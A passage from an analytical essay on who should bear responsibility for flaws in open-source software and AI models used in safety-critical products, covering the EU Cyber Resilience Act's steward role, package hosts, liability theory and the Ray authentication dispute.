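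*Qualification of Complex Pre-existing Software for Safety-critical Automotive Systems* describes qualification as so difficult that rewriting a component from scratch often takes less effort overall. The robot company could rewrite a parser for a single picture format, but it could not realistically rewrite its training framework. The ISO draft also allows a company to set a complexity limit above which it should not use a component at all. A training framework might well exceed that limit, and a company that wants a detector has no simpler kind of software to use instead.

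AI models add a further difficulty, because no one can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera. Newer standards therefore extend the manufacturer's work to data. ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers a model's datasets as well as the model. A manufacturer can test a parser from the outside, but if it downloads a finished model, it may not know what data went into it and can't reconstruct the training set. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* points out that many open-source language models would count as SOUP (software of unknown provenance) in a medical device, and concludes that device makers can't estimate the risks unless new rules require more documentation from upstream.

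### Whether manufacturers do the work

Even if manufacturers are best placed to check components, they may not do so. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, asked them about this in a January 2026 web survey, reported in *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026). The foundation reached the 843 respondents through its own subscriber list, partner communities and social media. Respondents who identified their organisation as a manufacturer answered extra questions, with between 194 and 219 answers to each. The foundation had run a similar survey a year earlier.

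| Manufacturers' answers | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usually rely on the open-source project to release a fix | 46% | 51% |
| Usually patch the component themselves | 20% | 23% |
| Regularly assess the security practices of the projects they use | 38% | 34% |
| Produce an SBOM for every product | 34% | 32% |
| Already send security fixes upstream | 16% | 19% |

With samples this small, year-to-year changes of a few points could easily be chance, so the overall levels are more informative. About a third of manufacturers say they regularly assess their components, and about a third have a full inventory of what is in their products.

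Lawson calls the 51% "passive" and describes companies that have no contact with a project and wait for a new version. But the question covered only how a company usually addresses a vulnerability and allowed one answer, so a company that reported the flaw, offered a patch and then waited for the official release could have chosen the same option. The other 66% do not all neglect their components either. In 2026, 47% said they relied on published updates or community reports, which is at least a weak check, and 11% said they did no monitoring.

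Other features of the survey probably make manufacturers look better than they are. Its respondents follow the Linux Foundation, so they are likely to know more about open source than the average manufacturer, and they were describing their own employers. The questions were also about security and didn't cover testing for silent bugs, so the survey can't show how many companies would notice a bug in a serving library that makes a system miss people at the edge of the picture.

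Manufacturers gave these answers almost two years before the CRA's due diligence duty takes effect, so the answers don't show what companies would do if they faced fines. Medical device makers take the steps above because they need approval to sell. The signs for the CRA are mixed. While 41% of manufacturers expected to comply fully by December 2027, 39% didn't know when they would. Some companies have tried to hand the work back to volunteers, including the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl, by sending them compliance requests.

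Lawson's figures support the claim that sellers can spread the cost. About 40% of manufacturers planned to raise prices because of the CRA, and those that had settled on a figure expected an average rise of 4%. But many sellers are small companies. Among small and medium-sized firms, 62% said more than three quarters of their products relied on open-source software, compared with 35% of larger organisations. A small robot maker would have more components to check per engineer than a large one.

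### What private copies cost

A company that finds a flaw in a component can repair its own copy and keep that copy private, which developers call a private fork. This fixes the product quickly, but whenever the original project releases a new version, the company has to merge the changes into its copy or fall behind.

Lawson estimates the cost of private forks using a separate 2025 Linux Foundation survey with 236 responses. The average organisation kept 86 private forks and spent 60 hours on each per release cycle. That comes to 5,160 hours per cycle, which is nearly three years of full-time work for one person and costs $258,000 at $50 an hour. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees had 7 forks and spent about $7,350 per cycle, while those with more than 5,000 had 136 forks and spent about $557,600.

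These are rough estimates. They multiply one average by another, so the total is wrong if the organisations with the most forks spend unusually little or unusually much on each. The $50 is a typical developer's pay and excludes overheads. A release cycle might last two weeks or a year.

Lawson concludes that contributing fixes upstream may become the only financially rational choice. That is plausible, since companies don't have to keep merging a fix once it is in the official version. But the survey doesn't measure the cost of getting a fix accepted, and the Linux Foundation has an interest in the answer. The figures show that many companies already spend heavily on maintaining open-source code. Because they keep their fixes private, the volunteer and every other user still have the flaw.

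### How flawed models reach users

Models from public hosts are a good test of whether people downstream check what they take, because the warnings are easy to find. Hugging Face shows results from a scanner, made by the security company Protect AI, that flags models with known security problems. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced where the 16,977 models that the scanner had flagged by January 2026 ended up. It searched the code on GitHub for each model's exact name, then looked for software packages, modified models and public web applications that depended on the model.

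Of the models, 3,757 (22%) appeared in 5,040 code repositories. Developers had trained 136 of the flagged models further for new purposes, a process called fine-tuning, which produced 419 more models. Another 657 appeared in the code of public applications on Hugging Face.

A flaw in one model can spread to others built from it. The scanner flagged a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, because loading its file can run hidden code. The model had about 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 repositories and 82 public applications. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which used a safer format.

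Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 program files, excluding test code, to see how developers loaded the flagged models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of who had made the model or whether the file was intact. The researchers also looked more closely at five widely used frameworks and found 533 places where the code unsafely loaded a model with this kind of flaw. In 272 of them, the loading function offered no protective setting, and in the other 261, developers had left the setting out or turned it off.

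This is weaker evidence about manufacturers than it looks. Public repositories include hobby projects and coursework, and most commercial code is private. A model's name in a program doesn't prove that the program runs the model, and the model named most often was one that Hugging Face made for testing. The scanner can also be wrong. The results do show that a public warning on a model's page often doesn't stop people from using the model in their code.

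Part of the reason is a lack of tools. For ordinary Python libraries, a developer can run a program that checks every dependency against lists of known vulnerabilities. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, so the robot company would have to look up each model itself. They also noticed that many frameworks rely on the same few functions to download and load models, so safer defaults in those functions would protect many products at once. In 2025, PyTorch's developers made the safe setting the default in the framework's main loading function, but a robot company can only correct its own code.

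### Thousands of packages and one company

One objection to seller responsibility is that no company can inspect everything it uses. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages in their reference stack. An engineer who reviewed one package each working day would need about fifty years to finish, and by then every version in the stack would be out of date.

Defenders of seller responsibility answer that a company should rank its components by risk and spend its time on the riskiest. The medical and car standards supply most of the criteria: how badly a failure could hurt someone, how much doubt there is about how the component was developed, and how complex it is. In the robot, the parser and the serving library lie between the camera and the brakes, so they rank near the top, while a package that charts battery use ranks near the bottom. The company can also design the product so that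 a component poses less risk. If the chart package runs on a separate computer that can't send commands to the brakes, its bugs can't stop the robot from braking.

Regulators don't always accept a ranking of components by risk. IEC 62304 may allow a manufacturer to give a lower safety class to parts it has separated from the dangerous ones. The FDA, however, sets the level of documentation for the whole device, and the Johner Institute notes that this level applies to every ready-made component.

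Ranking also requires a complete list of components, and about two thirds of the manufacturers in Lawson's survey either don't have one for every product or don't know whether they do. A ranking that works well for functional defects may also work badly for security flaws. A package that draws charts plays no part in detecting people, but if it runs on the training computers, an attacker who takes control of it can alter the detector's weights. Log4j, which caused one of the worst security emergencies of recent years, only recorded what other software was doing. A company therefore needs a second ranking, based on what an attacker could reach by controlling each component, and many packages with minor functions will rank higher on it.

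The training framework, at the top of the list, is a harder problem. It is complex, and a silent bug in it could make the detector miss people, so it deserves as much attention as the parser. But the robot company has little chance of finding such a bug by inspection, since five specialised testing methods together caught only about a third of the known bugs in one part of PyTorch. The company can test the finished detector on pictures from its own warehouses and keep a laser scanner that works without the model. Those checks could reveal that the detector misses crouching workers, if the company thought to photograph some, but they would not show whether the cause was the framework, the dataset or the company's own code.

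## The case for giving foundations and package hosts limited duties

Some safety work suits an intermediary, such as the foundation that hosts a project or the service that distributes it. A manufacturer can't change the version of a component that everyone else downloads, and the volunteers who maintain it can't answer every company that uses it. The CRA's light treatment of foundations and distribution services resulted from a dispute over the law's first draft.

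### How the steward role arose

The European Commission's proposal of September 2022 had no separate category for open-source stewards. It excluded open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity" but did not define commercial activity, so a foundation that took sponsorship from companies couldn't tell whether it had no duties or all the duties of a manufacturer.

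Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the largest public repository of open-source Java components, collected the early objections in spring 2023. Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, a non-profit that writes software for the internet's naming and routing systems, thought the security requirements reasonable but complained that the paperwork would be "tough to impossible" for small developers. The Eclipse Foundation wanted any burden to fall on the companies that use the software commercially. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, asked lawmakers to base responsibility on who earns money from the software rather than on where the code came from. In April 2023, Eclipse and 12 other organisations sent the Commission an open letter warning of a "chilling effect" on open-source development.

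In the Open Source Initiative's *The Cyber Resilience Act introduces uncertainty*, Simon Phipps predicted that the act would lead some projects to withdraw their code and others to block downloads from European addresses. Phipps argued that the size of the European market would not deter them, because a programmer in Nebraska who earns nothing when someone in Europe profits from the code loses nothing by blocking Europe. Small news sites had already blocked European readers rather than work out their duties under EU privacy law. The prediction is plausible, but nobody can check it, because the law changed before it took effect.

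The European Parliament's first attempt to fix this, a committee draft of July 2023, would have made matters worse for some projects. A project would generally count as commercial if company employees were its main contributors and could decide which changes to accept. Regular donations from companies would also count against it. A training framework run by engineers from chip makers and cloud providers would probably have failed both tests. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* warned that projects might respond by banning company employees, and that companies might forbid their staff to contribute. GitHub, itself a large code host, preferred the version drafted by the member states' governments.

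GitHub also objected to a duty to report exploited flaws to the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, because a report about an unrepaired flaw can leak. The final Act kept that deadline, although a national response team may delay passing the warning on to other countries in exceptional cases.

At the end of November 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the governments reached a compromise that created the steward, with what recital 19 calls a "light-touch and tailor-made regulatory regime". Lasota, in *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments*, credits the joint campaign by open-source organisations with broad changes to the text. But the campaigners had not asked for a new role. In *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, the Open Source Initiative wanted the law to exclude everything that happens before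 commercial deployment, and argued that even the largest foundations had no compliance staff and would have to hire a whole new department. The programme for *CRA Q&A on Open Source Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act*, a session at the yearly open-source conference FOSDEM in Brussels, describes developers as confused and concerned by a "last-minute addition".

### What a foundation can do that others can't

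Someone who discovers that a crafted model file can take over a training framework needs a private way to tell the developers, because attackers also read public bug lists. A volunteer may be on holiday or may have stopped reading email, but a foundation can staff one address for all its projects and keep it running when individual maintainers leave.

A foundation may also be the only party able to notice certain attacks. Suppose it runs the server that turns the framework's source code into the files people download, and an attacker breaks in and alters those files. The maintainers see nothing wrong because the source code has not changed, and the robot company sees an ordinary release from the usual address. The evidence is in the server's logs, which the foundation has. This is a good reason for the CRA to require a steward to report severe incidents on its own systems, even if the steward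 writes no code.

Giving foundations some of these duties would also reduce duplicate work. A hundred manufacturers may each ask the same maintainer how the project handles flaws. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, compares these duplicate requests to a "denial-of-service attack", in which someone disables a website by flooding it with traffic. A single manufacturer has little reason to do this work for its competitors, but a foundation can publish the answers and reuse its templates and training across all the projects it hosts.

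None of this gives a foundation control over the code. The law assumes that a steward imposes policies on a project, as Rybczynska (2025) notes in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, which introduces a white paper from the Eclipse Foundation's working group on the Act. But many projects write their own security policies, and the steward supplies servers and coordination. The case is therefore convincing for duties about process, such as keeping a reporting address open, but not for making a foundation answer for whether the framework's arithmetic is right.

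### A steward's working routine

OpenSSF has written a playbook for stewards that turns Article 24 into tasks. The first is to decide, for each project, whether the organisation is a steward at all, since no authority appoints it. A foundation that stops giving a project sustained support may cease to be its steward and should tell users so.

The next item is the security policy, usually a text file at the top of the project's code repository. It should state which software it covers and where to send a report, preferably in private. It can also say how fast the project tries to reply, which problems it counts as vulnerabilities and how long it supports each version. The support period would help the robot company, which needs to know whether anyone will still be repairing the framework in three years.

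The steward also prepares for questions from the authorities by naming a contact, listing the projects it supports and keeping records of what it did about each report. OpenSSF says authorities may ask about the steward's role, its policy and its notifications, but not for an SBOM or a risk assessment. Article 24 supports much of this, because the only documentation it requires stewards to hand over is the policy. However, it also requires them to cooperate in reducing the risks that software poses, and an authority could interpret that duty more broadly than OpenSSF does. OpenSSF is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many projects and would benefit from the narrower interpretation.

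A steward that has to report something must meet the same deadlines as a manufacturer. The EU's reporting website may make that awkward for a foundation with hundreds of projects. Rico (2026), in *Minutes from the Cyber Resilience SIG meeting on 2026-08-17*, notes that the site accepts only manual entries and allows each organisation two accounts. Zimmermann (2026), in *CRA updates*, expected no automated connection before 2027. Stewards have until December 2027, so there is still time to improve the site.

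OpenSSF recommends further help that the law doesn't require, such as publishing lists of dependencies and training small companies. The playbook covers only security, so it wouldn't apply to a silent bug in the training framework.

### Which AI projects have a steward

PyTorch almost certainly has a steward. Meta created the framework and in 2022 handed it to the Linux Foundation, whose PyTorch Foundation now runs it. The founding board members came from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. In 2025 the PyTorch Foundation also took in vLLM (a serving library for language models), DeepSpeed (a training library) and Ray (which spreads work over many computers). It is less clear which legal person is the steward. OpenSSF's playbook shows the Linux Foundation's sub-foundations as possible stewards in a diagram whose title ends in a question mark.

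Other AI libraries belong to companies, such as Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers, and each company's role depends on how it earns money from its library. A charity called NumFOCUS handles the money for NumPy, the numerical array library on which much of Python's AI software depends. According to the FOSDEM programme, developers worried that such a sponsor might become a steward against its will. A sponsor that did would need a policy, but it would have no reporting duties if it only handled donations.

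A file parser that one person publishes under their own name has no steward, and heise online's report suggests that most projects are in that position. Stewardship therefore covers large shared frameworks better than small libraries, which are more likely to lack an address for reporting problems.

### Duties without money

Critics object that the law gives foundations work but no money to do it. Schoo, Kroker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anerkennung und Besserstellung von Open-Source-Software-Stewards*, a policy brief from the German Informatics Society, that the CRA includes no scheme to compensate stewards. They cite a survey in which about 73% of German companies used open-source components, but only about half of those companies helped develop them. Public funding mostly goes to individual projects for a limited time.

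The brief recommends that Germany recognise stewards whatever their legal form and protect them from liability. It also calls for direct public funding for stewards and charitable tax status, which would exempt their work on securing the software supply chain from corporate and trade tax.

These proposals may be sensible, but the brief overstates the burden on stewards. Article 24 does not oblige them to repair anything, whereas the brief describes them as having to keep components secure to the state of the art and repair vulnerabilities continuously and on time. A small foundation could meet the legal minimum with a short policy, a working email address and someone to answer the authorities. The larger burden is likely to come from manufacturers who expect more than the law requires.

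In the Linux Foundation's January 2026 survey, 61% of the 28 self-identified stewards who answered had a policy for handling security reports, and 50% said they needed money most. The sample was not random, and even a random sample this small could be off by about 18 points in either direction. Still, about 11 of these organisations had no such policy, the main thing the Act will require of them, with nearly two years left before the deadline.

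Lack of money also affects some foundations more than others. The companies that founded the PyTorch Foundation sell products that depend on PyTorch and can easily pay for a security team. A charity that looks after thirty scientific libraries has no such members, so a light duty that could be trivial for the PyTorch Foundation could seriously distract the charity from its other work.

### A reason not to form an organisation

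Only a legal person can be a steward, so a group of volunteers can avoid the role by never forming a legal entity. That would be bad for everyone who relies on their work, because a registered association can hold a bank account, sign a contract for a security audit and pass control to new people when the founders leave. An existing foundation could similarly avoid duties for its less popular projects by dropping them.

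People who can't afford a lawyer may avoid incorporating because they fear the duties, even if the usual reply is right that the duties are light and authorities can't fine a steward. The FOSDEM programme mentions a fear that compliance "could financially ruin projects". There is no evidence yet that groups are avoiding incorporation, and little could exist before the duties begin in December 2027. If it happens, the solution would be to attach the duties to what a group does, such as running servers, and to fund them. Extending the duties to unpaid individuals would bring back the problem that the compromise solved.

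### Companies that help a little

FSFE's *The role of the Cyber Resilience Act for Free Software* (December 2025) described the relationship between projects, possible stewards and manufacturers as only partly defined. The Commission's July 2026 guidance settled some of this, but it did not settle how much support an organisation must provide to count as a steward.

OpenSSF's playbook shows the difficulty with examples from Japanese developers. In the robot's case, suppose a camera maker outside Europe publishes a free driver for its camera, and the robot company builds the camera and driver into a product for the EU. On OpenSSF's reading, the camera maker is a steward if the driver meets the Act's definition of open source, professional use in the EU was foreseeable, and the camera maker gives the driver substantial support. Otherwise the Act doesn't apply to the camera maker. If the camera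 maker goes out of business and a dealer passes on the old driver with the cameras, the dealer probably has no duties under the Act either, unless it takes over developing the driver in the open.

OpenSSF warns that these answers are not legal rulings, and the meaning of "substantial" is open to dispute. The camera maker may therefore decide that keeping its driver private is safer. The uncertainty matters less to the warehouse worker, because the robot company has to check the driver no matter who published it.

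### Selling a statement about security

Some open-source organisations think that stewards could earn the money they need by helping manufacturers with due diligence. This help could include attestations, which Eddie Knight explains on the OpenSSF blog (2026) are claims that one party makes to another. Telling someone your name is an attestation, and showing a photo ID that they can look up in a database is a stronger one. For a component, the claim might be that two people approve every change, or that a particular file came from a particular version of the source code.

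The European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes for such claims. Under these programmes, developers, users and third parties could assess whether a component meets some or all of the Act's requirements. The robot company could then assess the parser, or pay an auditor to do it, without any work from the volunteer.

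The economic argument is that one attestation can replace many separate checks. Suppose 200 companies each spend two days finding out how the parser's author handles flaws, for a total of 400 days. If one person instead spends ten days writing an attestation that all of them accept, the companies save most of that time and could share some of the saving with the project. SFSCON's slide presentation *The CRA is an Open Source sustainability law* (2025) gives this as the reason manufacturers would fund stewards. Giacomoni's joint statement, from the same working group as the Eclipse white paper, proposes free basic attestations and more detailed levels above them, with money going directly to each project.

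The FreeBSD Foundation, which supports the FreeBSD operating system, set a precedent in 2024 when it published an attestation for companies that had to meet American rules on secure development. The mailing-list discussion *Kicking off the CRA Attestations project* mentions this example, along with the idea of a fee based on the buyer's size.

In *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, Neag, who advises OpenSSF on EU policy, argues against the plan. Neag expects buyers to write a signed statement into contracts and audits until it works like a warranty, which open-source licences exclude. A foundation that doesn't direct the programmers can't vouch for what they do, and the statement would be out of date by the time a manufacturer used it. In its playbook, OpenSSF also tells stewards never to certify compliance for downstream users. An Eclipse Foundation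 project proposal, however, says stewards should be able to write attestations.

Neag and Knight disagree less than they seem to. Neag's preferred alternative includes automatic records of how a file was built, tied to that file by a digital signature. Those records are attestations in Knight's sense. Neag rejects having a person or foundation sign to say that a component is good enough. A steward doesn't know the robot, so it can't truthfully state that the parser is safe in it, but it can truthfully state that it received twelve flaw reports last year and closed eleven, and the robot company can decide what to make of that.

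Neag's objection to "pay-to-comply" is harder to answer. If a steward publishes its attestation, companies can use it without paying. If it reserves the attestation for those who pay, small manufacturers lose access to security information, and buyers may treat projects that can't afford an attestation as unreliable even if their code is sound. Free basic attestations reduce the harm from restricting access, but the better they are, the less reason anyone has to buy the detailed version. If third parties can write attestations, consultants might also press volunteers for information and then keep the fee.

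The Commission had still not set up an attestation programme in September 2026. Commission slides shown at FOSDEM that February listed a study of attestations among the work still to come, and Germany's federal cybersecurity office and the Free Software Foundation Europe ran a survey on possible designs the same month. By June, according to the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), attestation was a priority, and the Commission expected a contractor's final report shortly. The Eclipse Foundation (2026) working group was still meeting on the subject in July. To set up a programme, the Commission would have to adopt further legislation, and the Parliament or the governments could object, so stewards can't count on this income before their duties start.

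An attestation would also cover only the CRA's security requirements, so even a perfect one for the training framework would not show whether the detector finds crouching people.

### What package hosts can and cannot stop

The 2022 proposal also worried package hosts. In December 2022, Brian Fox of Sonatype warned that liability under the draft could make it prudent for Maven Central, PyPI and npm, the main host for JavaScript libraries, to cut off the EU. The Python Software Foundation asked for an explicit exception for repositories that serve the public. Hosts got most of what they wanted by July 2023, when the committee draft stated that hosting open-source software does not in itself put it on the market. The final Act says much the same.

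Hosts nevertheless do a lot of security work voluntarily, and they can act faster than anyone else. Since January 2024, PyPI has required two-factor authentication from everyone who uploads a package, so an attacker cannot publish a false version with only a stolen password. It also lets projects publish from an automated build service with credentials that expire within minutes, which leaves an attacker less to steal. Outside security firms scan new uploads and report suspicious ones. PyPI's staff can then quarantine a project, as they did with the AI library LiteLLM, so nobody can install it while they investigate.

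The argument for turning such practices into duties is that one change at a host protects every user, including companies that check nothing. If the parser's author reuses an old password, the robot company may never find out, but PyPI can refuse the login. A duty to secure accounts and act quickly on credible warnings would require little that PyPI doesn't already do, but it would matter more for hosts with weaker rules.

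A duty to guarantee that packages are safe would be very different, because a host can't detect every malicious package. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's computer or build service, the upload arrives with valid credentials. Scanners look for known signs of malice and can miss code that is new or well hidden. A host liable for every miss might screen each release before publishing it, which would delay even urgent fixes, or it might leave, as Fox predicted.

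Warnings also have limits. Nguyen and colleagues found that thousands of the models that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged still appeared in public code. Blocking downloads would be more effective than a label, but it would also cut products off from harmless models that the scanner had flagged by mistake.

A host cannot detect functional defects, because it would need to know what each user wanted the component for. A serving library that draws bounding boxes in the wrong place contains nothing suspicious, and neither does a dataset with no pictures of people crouching. Even when a host does catch a bad version, it can only stop new downloads. Robots already running that version will keep running it until the robot company replaces it.

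## The case for holding the releaser to what only the releaser controls

Only the releaser decides a library's default settings, what goes into the official version, and when to announce a fault it already knows about. A package host can refuse a suspicious upload, but it can't change how a library behaves once someone installs it. On this view, a releaser's duty should extend only as far as its control. The start-up behind the robot's serving library would answer for the library's default settings but not for how fast the robot drives.

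### The least-cost avoider

The reasoning comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to hold liable whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost. That party, the least-cost avoider, then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

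Suppose the serving library has a control page through which engineers load new models onto robots. The page can require a password or be open to anyone who reaches it. The table compares two ways of protecting 2,000 companies that use the library. All the numbers are invented. Attackers hit one in ten of the companies whose page is open, and each victim loses 500 hours of work.

| Invented figures, in hours unless stated | The start-up turns the password on for everyone | Each company has to turn it on |
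|---|---|---|
| Start-up's work | 300 | 0 |
| Companies' work | 1,000 (half an hour each) | 5,400 (three hours each for the 1,800 that do it) |
| Number of companies left open | 20 (1% switch the password off) | 200 (10% never turn it on) |
| Harm from attacks | 1,000 (2 attacks) | 10,000 (20 attacks) |
| Total cost | 2,300 | 15,400 |

Setting the default upstream saves 13,100 hours, mostly because fewer companies are left exposed. With these figures, it saves time once the library has 45 users.

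The answer changes if the right setting depends on the product. For example, how confident the detector must be before the robot brakes depends on the camera, the aisles and the braking distance. Each company has to test its own value whatever default the start-up ships, so a duty on the start-up would add work and save the companies almost none.

Defaults can affect accuracy as well as security. To prevent resizing mismatches like those in the *SysNoise* tests, the start-up could make its library stop with an error when a model's training used a different resizing method. Every user would then find out about the mismatch.

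The table also shows why a releaser might not act without a legal duty. The start-up does 300 hours of work, and other companies get the benefit. A company with paying customers can probably spare the time. But if Depierre is right that hobbyists spend one or two hours a month on their projects, a volunteer would need between 12 and 25 years to do the same work. The volunteer might still be the least-cost avoider in theory, but a legal duty would not give them the time to do the work.

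### Two answers from the same theory

Two American legal scholars start from this theory and reach different conclusions. Sharma (2023), in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, identifies the companies that build open-source code into their products as the least-cost avoiders. They are the first commercial users to handle the code, and they alone control how it goes into a product. They can scan it, record it and warn their customers. Sharma cites an estimate that dealing with a vulnerable component while writing the software costs about 1% of what it costs to replace it after release. Sharma argues that shifting the burden to open-source developers would be unfair and would backfire by leaving fewer people to maintain the code.

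Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, replies that maintainers often know best how their code works and how it breaks. Under a leading summary of American product law, the maker of a part is already liable if the part is defective or if the maker plays a substantial role in fitting it into the final product. Some commentators would also hold the maker responsible wherever it has more expertise than the assembler and can more practically find or correct the fault. Choi thinks leaving all inspection to the seller is impractical because software components keep changing after the seller checks them.

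Much of the disagreement comes from having different kinds of developers in mind. Sharma describes the open-source community as volunteers, and Sharma's answer is convincing for the parser's author. But Sharma also compares software to cars, where the law holds "every commercial link in the supply chain" accountable if it could have found and fixed the defect. A start-up that publishes a library to attract customers is arguably such a link.

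### Tainted food, tainted blood and donated code

Someone who gives software away may still be liable for harm it causes, though many people assume otherwise. Schneier on Security's *Software Liabilities and Free Software* gives the usual reason for that assumption, which is that a free gift involves no buyer or seller and therefore no contract. It adds that if courts failed to see this, lawmakers could protect developers as they protect Good Samaritans, people who volunteer to help others. The lack of a contract is a defense against companies that download the code, but not against the injured warehouse worker, who would sue in tort.

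Choi argues that tort law doesn't excuse people's carelessness just because they were being generous. American charities no longer have a general immunity, and lawmakers who wanted to encourage donations have granted only narrower protections. A 1996 federal law protects people who donate food in good faith, unless they cause injury through gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Almost every state protects suppliers of donated blood from strict liability, which would make them pay even if they had taken every care, but patients can still sue them for negligence.

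Choi would treat donated code much like donated food or blood. Developers could be liable for gross negligence, which covers only obviously bad practice, or for professional negligence, which compares their work with the customs of their profession. The choice depends partly on what policymakers think is in short supply. Food donors get a lenient rule in a country that wastes a lot of good food. Choi sees too much poor code and too few skilled maintainers, so finds blood the closer comparison. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi extends the argument to openly released AI models.

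One weakness in the comparison is that people who donate food or blood know what the recipient will do with it, while the parser's author may never have heard of the robot. Choi also acknowledges that software has no agreed safety code like those for food, so a volunteer would find it hard to know how much care is enough. Many individual contributors couldn't pay damages anyway. Choi still thinks the threat of liability would help by discouraging casual amateurs, but that helps only if someone else takes over the libraries they leave behind.

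Few scholars share Choi's position. Choi cites a 2024 review of legal scholarship that found no article in favour of making open-source developers liable.

### Safe harbours and duties that grow with size

Meyers and Gibert (2024), in *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software*, suggest a much narrower exception, under which developers who knowingly distribute malicious code should perhaps be liable. They take seriously the worry that wider liability would drive volunteers away.

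They also doubt that making sellers liable would lead to repairs upstream. A seller might instead write more of its own code or restrict its engineers to pre-approved components. Their employer, Chainguard, sells vetted components, so it would benefit if they were right. But the prediction is plausible, and if it came true, the official version of a component could keep its unsafe default while careful companies protected only themselves.

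Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, argue that American law currently rewards the wrong kind of openness. A developer who publishes a model "as is" and gives up all control over it can argue that someone else caused any later harm, while one who also publishes safety tests and operating records gives injured people evidence to use in court. They would like scholars to design a rule that penalises reckless releases of dangerous components but protects developers from liability (a "safe harbour") for disclosures that help others audit and improve those components. The start-up could then publish a list of its library's known faults without worrying that the list would be used against it in court.

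Nobel and colleagues present this as a research agenda and see serious obstacles. Any expansion of liability could ruin community projects, which can't afford lawsuits or insurance. American free-speech law might also protect the publication of source code, datasets or model weights.

Duties could also grow with the size of the organisation. In discussing code hosts, Choi cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm's suggestion that the standard of care should rise faster than the number of users. For releasers, that test alone would put the heaviest duty on a volunteer whose parser happened to become popular. A law could instead use revenue to decide whether a duty applies at all, because revenue is a better guide to who can carry it. The CRA already ties its maximum fines to turnover. The number of users could then determine how demanding the duty is, since it better indicates how much damage a mistake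 could do.

### The dispute over Ray

The robot company might train its detector with Ray, which spreads the work over a group of computers called a cluster. Anyscale developed Ray and also sells a hosted version. A Ray cluster is designed to run the code that users send it, but for years the free version had no built-in authentication, so it didn't check who was sending the code.

In November 2023, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities listed Ray's missing authentication as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. It was one of five reports about Ray published around the same time. Anyscale said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed the other four but that the missing authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

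Anyscale had designed Ray to run inside a network that outsiders can't reach, and anyone inside was supposed to be able to run code. The company also feared that a login would provide a "facade of security" and that users would neglect to secure the network around Ray. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

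Some users had left their clusters open to the internet anyway. In March 2024, TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw for seven months, according to the security company Oligo. Some had hijacked the computers to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers but told TechTarget it had seen about 500 exposed internet addresses, which might belong to hundreds of organisations. Anyscale said it knew of no customers who had reported related malicious activity. That statement didn't cover people who ran the free version themselves.

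A later campaign spread from one cluster to the next. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, though attackers may not have broken into all of them.

The day after Oligo published its findings, Anyscale released a tool for users. TechTarget called it an authentication tool, but Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, which summarizes Anyscale's announcement, describes it as a check for open ports, the network entrances to a cluster. Kime's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* (2024) quotes Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca as saying that Ray could at least have blocked access from outside the local network by default.

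Ray added authentication in version 2.52.0 in November 2025, two years after the CVE. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025), Saglam, writing for Anyscale, explained that when the feature is on, requests must carry a token, a secret that all the computers in a cluster share. Anyscale already protected its own services in a comparable way. But the feature was off by default, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists that default as a separate flaw in *CVE-2025-34351 Detail*.

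In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added another Ray flaw, which could expose developers' own machines, to its list of exploited flaws. Version 2.52.0 had fixed it nine months earlier. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, advised users to upgrade and turn on token authentication, which would also block this kind of attack. By then, Anyscale was working to make token authentication the default.

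According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns token authentication on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. In 2.59, a user who starts a cluster from the command line without a token gets a warning, but the cluster still runs unprotected. In 2.61, the cluster does not start without a token unless the user has turned authentication off.

The change makes some work for users, because every computer in a cluster needs the same token. It also doesn't replace network security. According to the documentation, users still shouldn't connect clusters directly to the internet without encryption, so Anyscale was right that a login would not be enough. The original CVE was still marked as disputed in October 2026, when OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in another vulnerability database, last changed.

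### What each view would have required of Anyscale and its users

If only the users were responsible, a robot company with a Ray cluster would have had to read the documentation, close the cluster to outsiders and check that it was closed. That is reasonable to ask of a company whose robots can injure people, because an attacker who got into the cluster could alter the detector's weights.

But the company might not have known it had a problem. Kime notes that some vulnerability scanners leave out disputed entries. The CRA's duty to check components probably wouldn't have helped either, because Ray would have stayed on the training computers.

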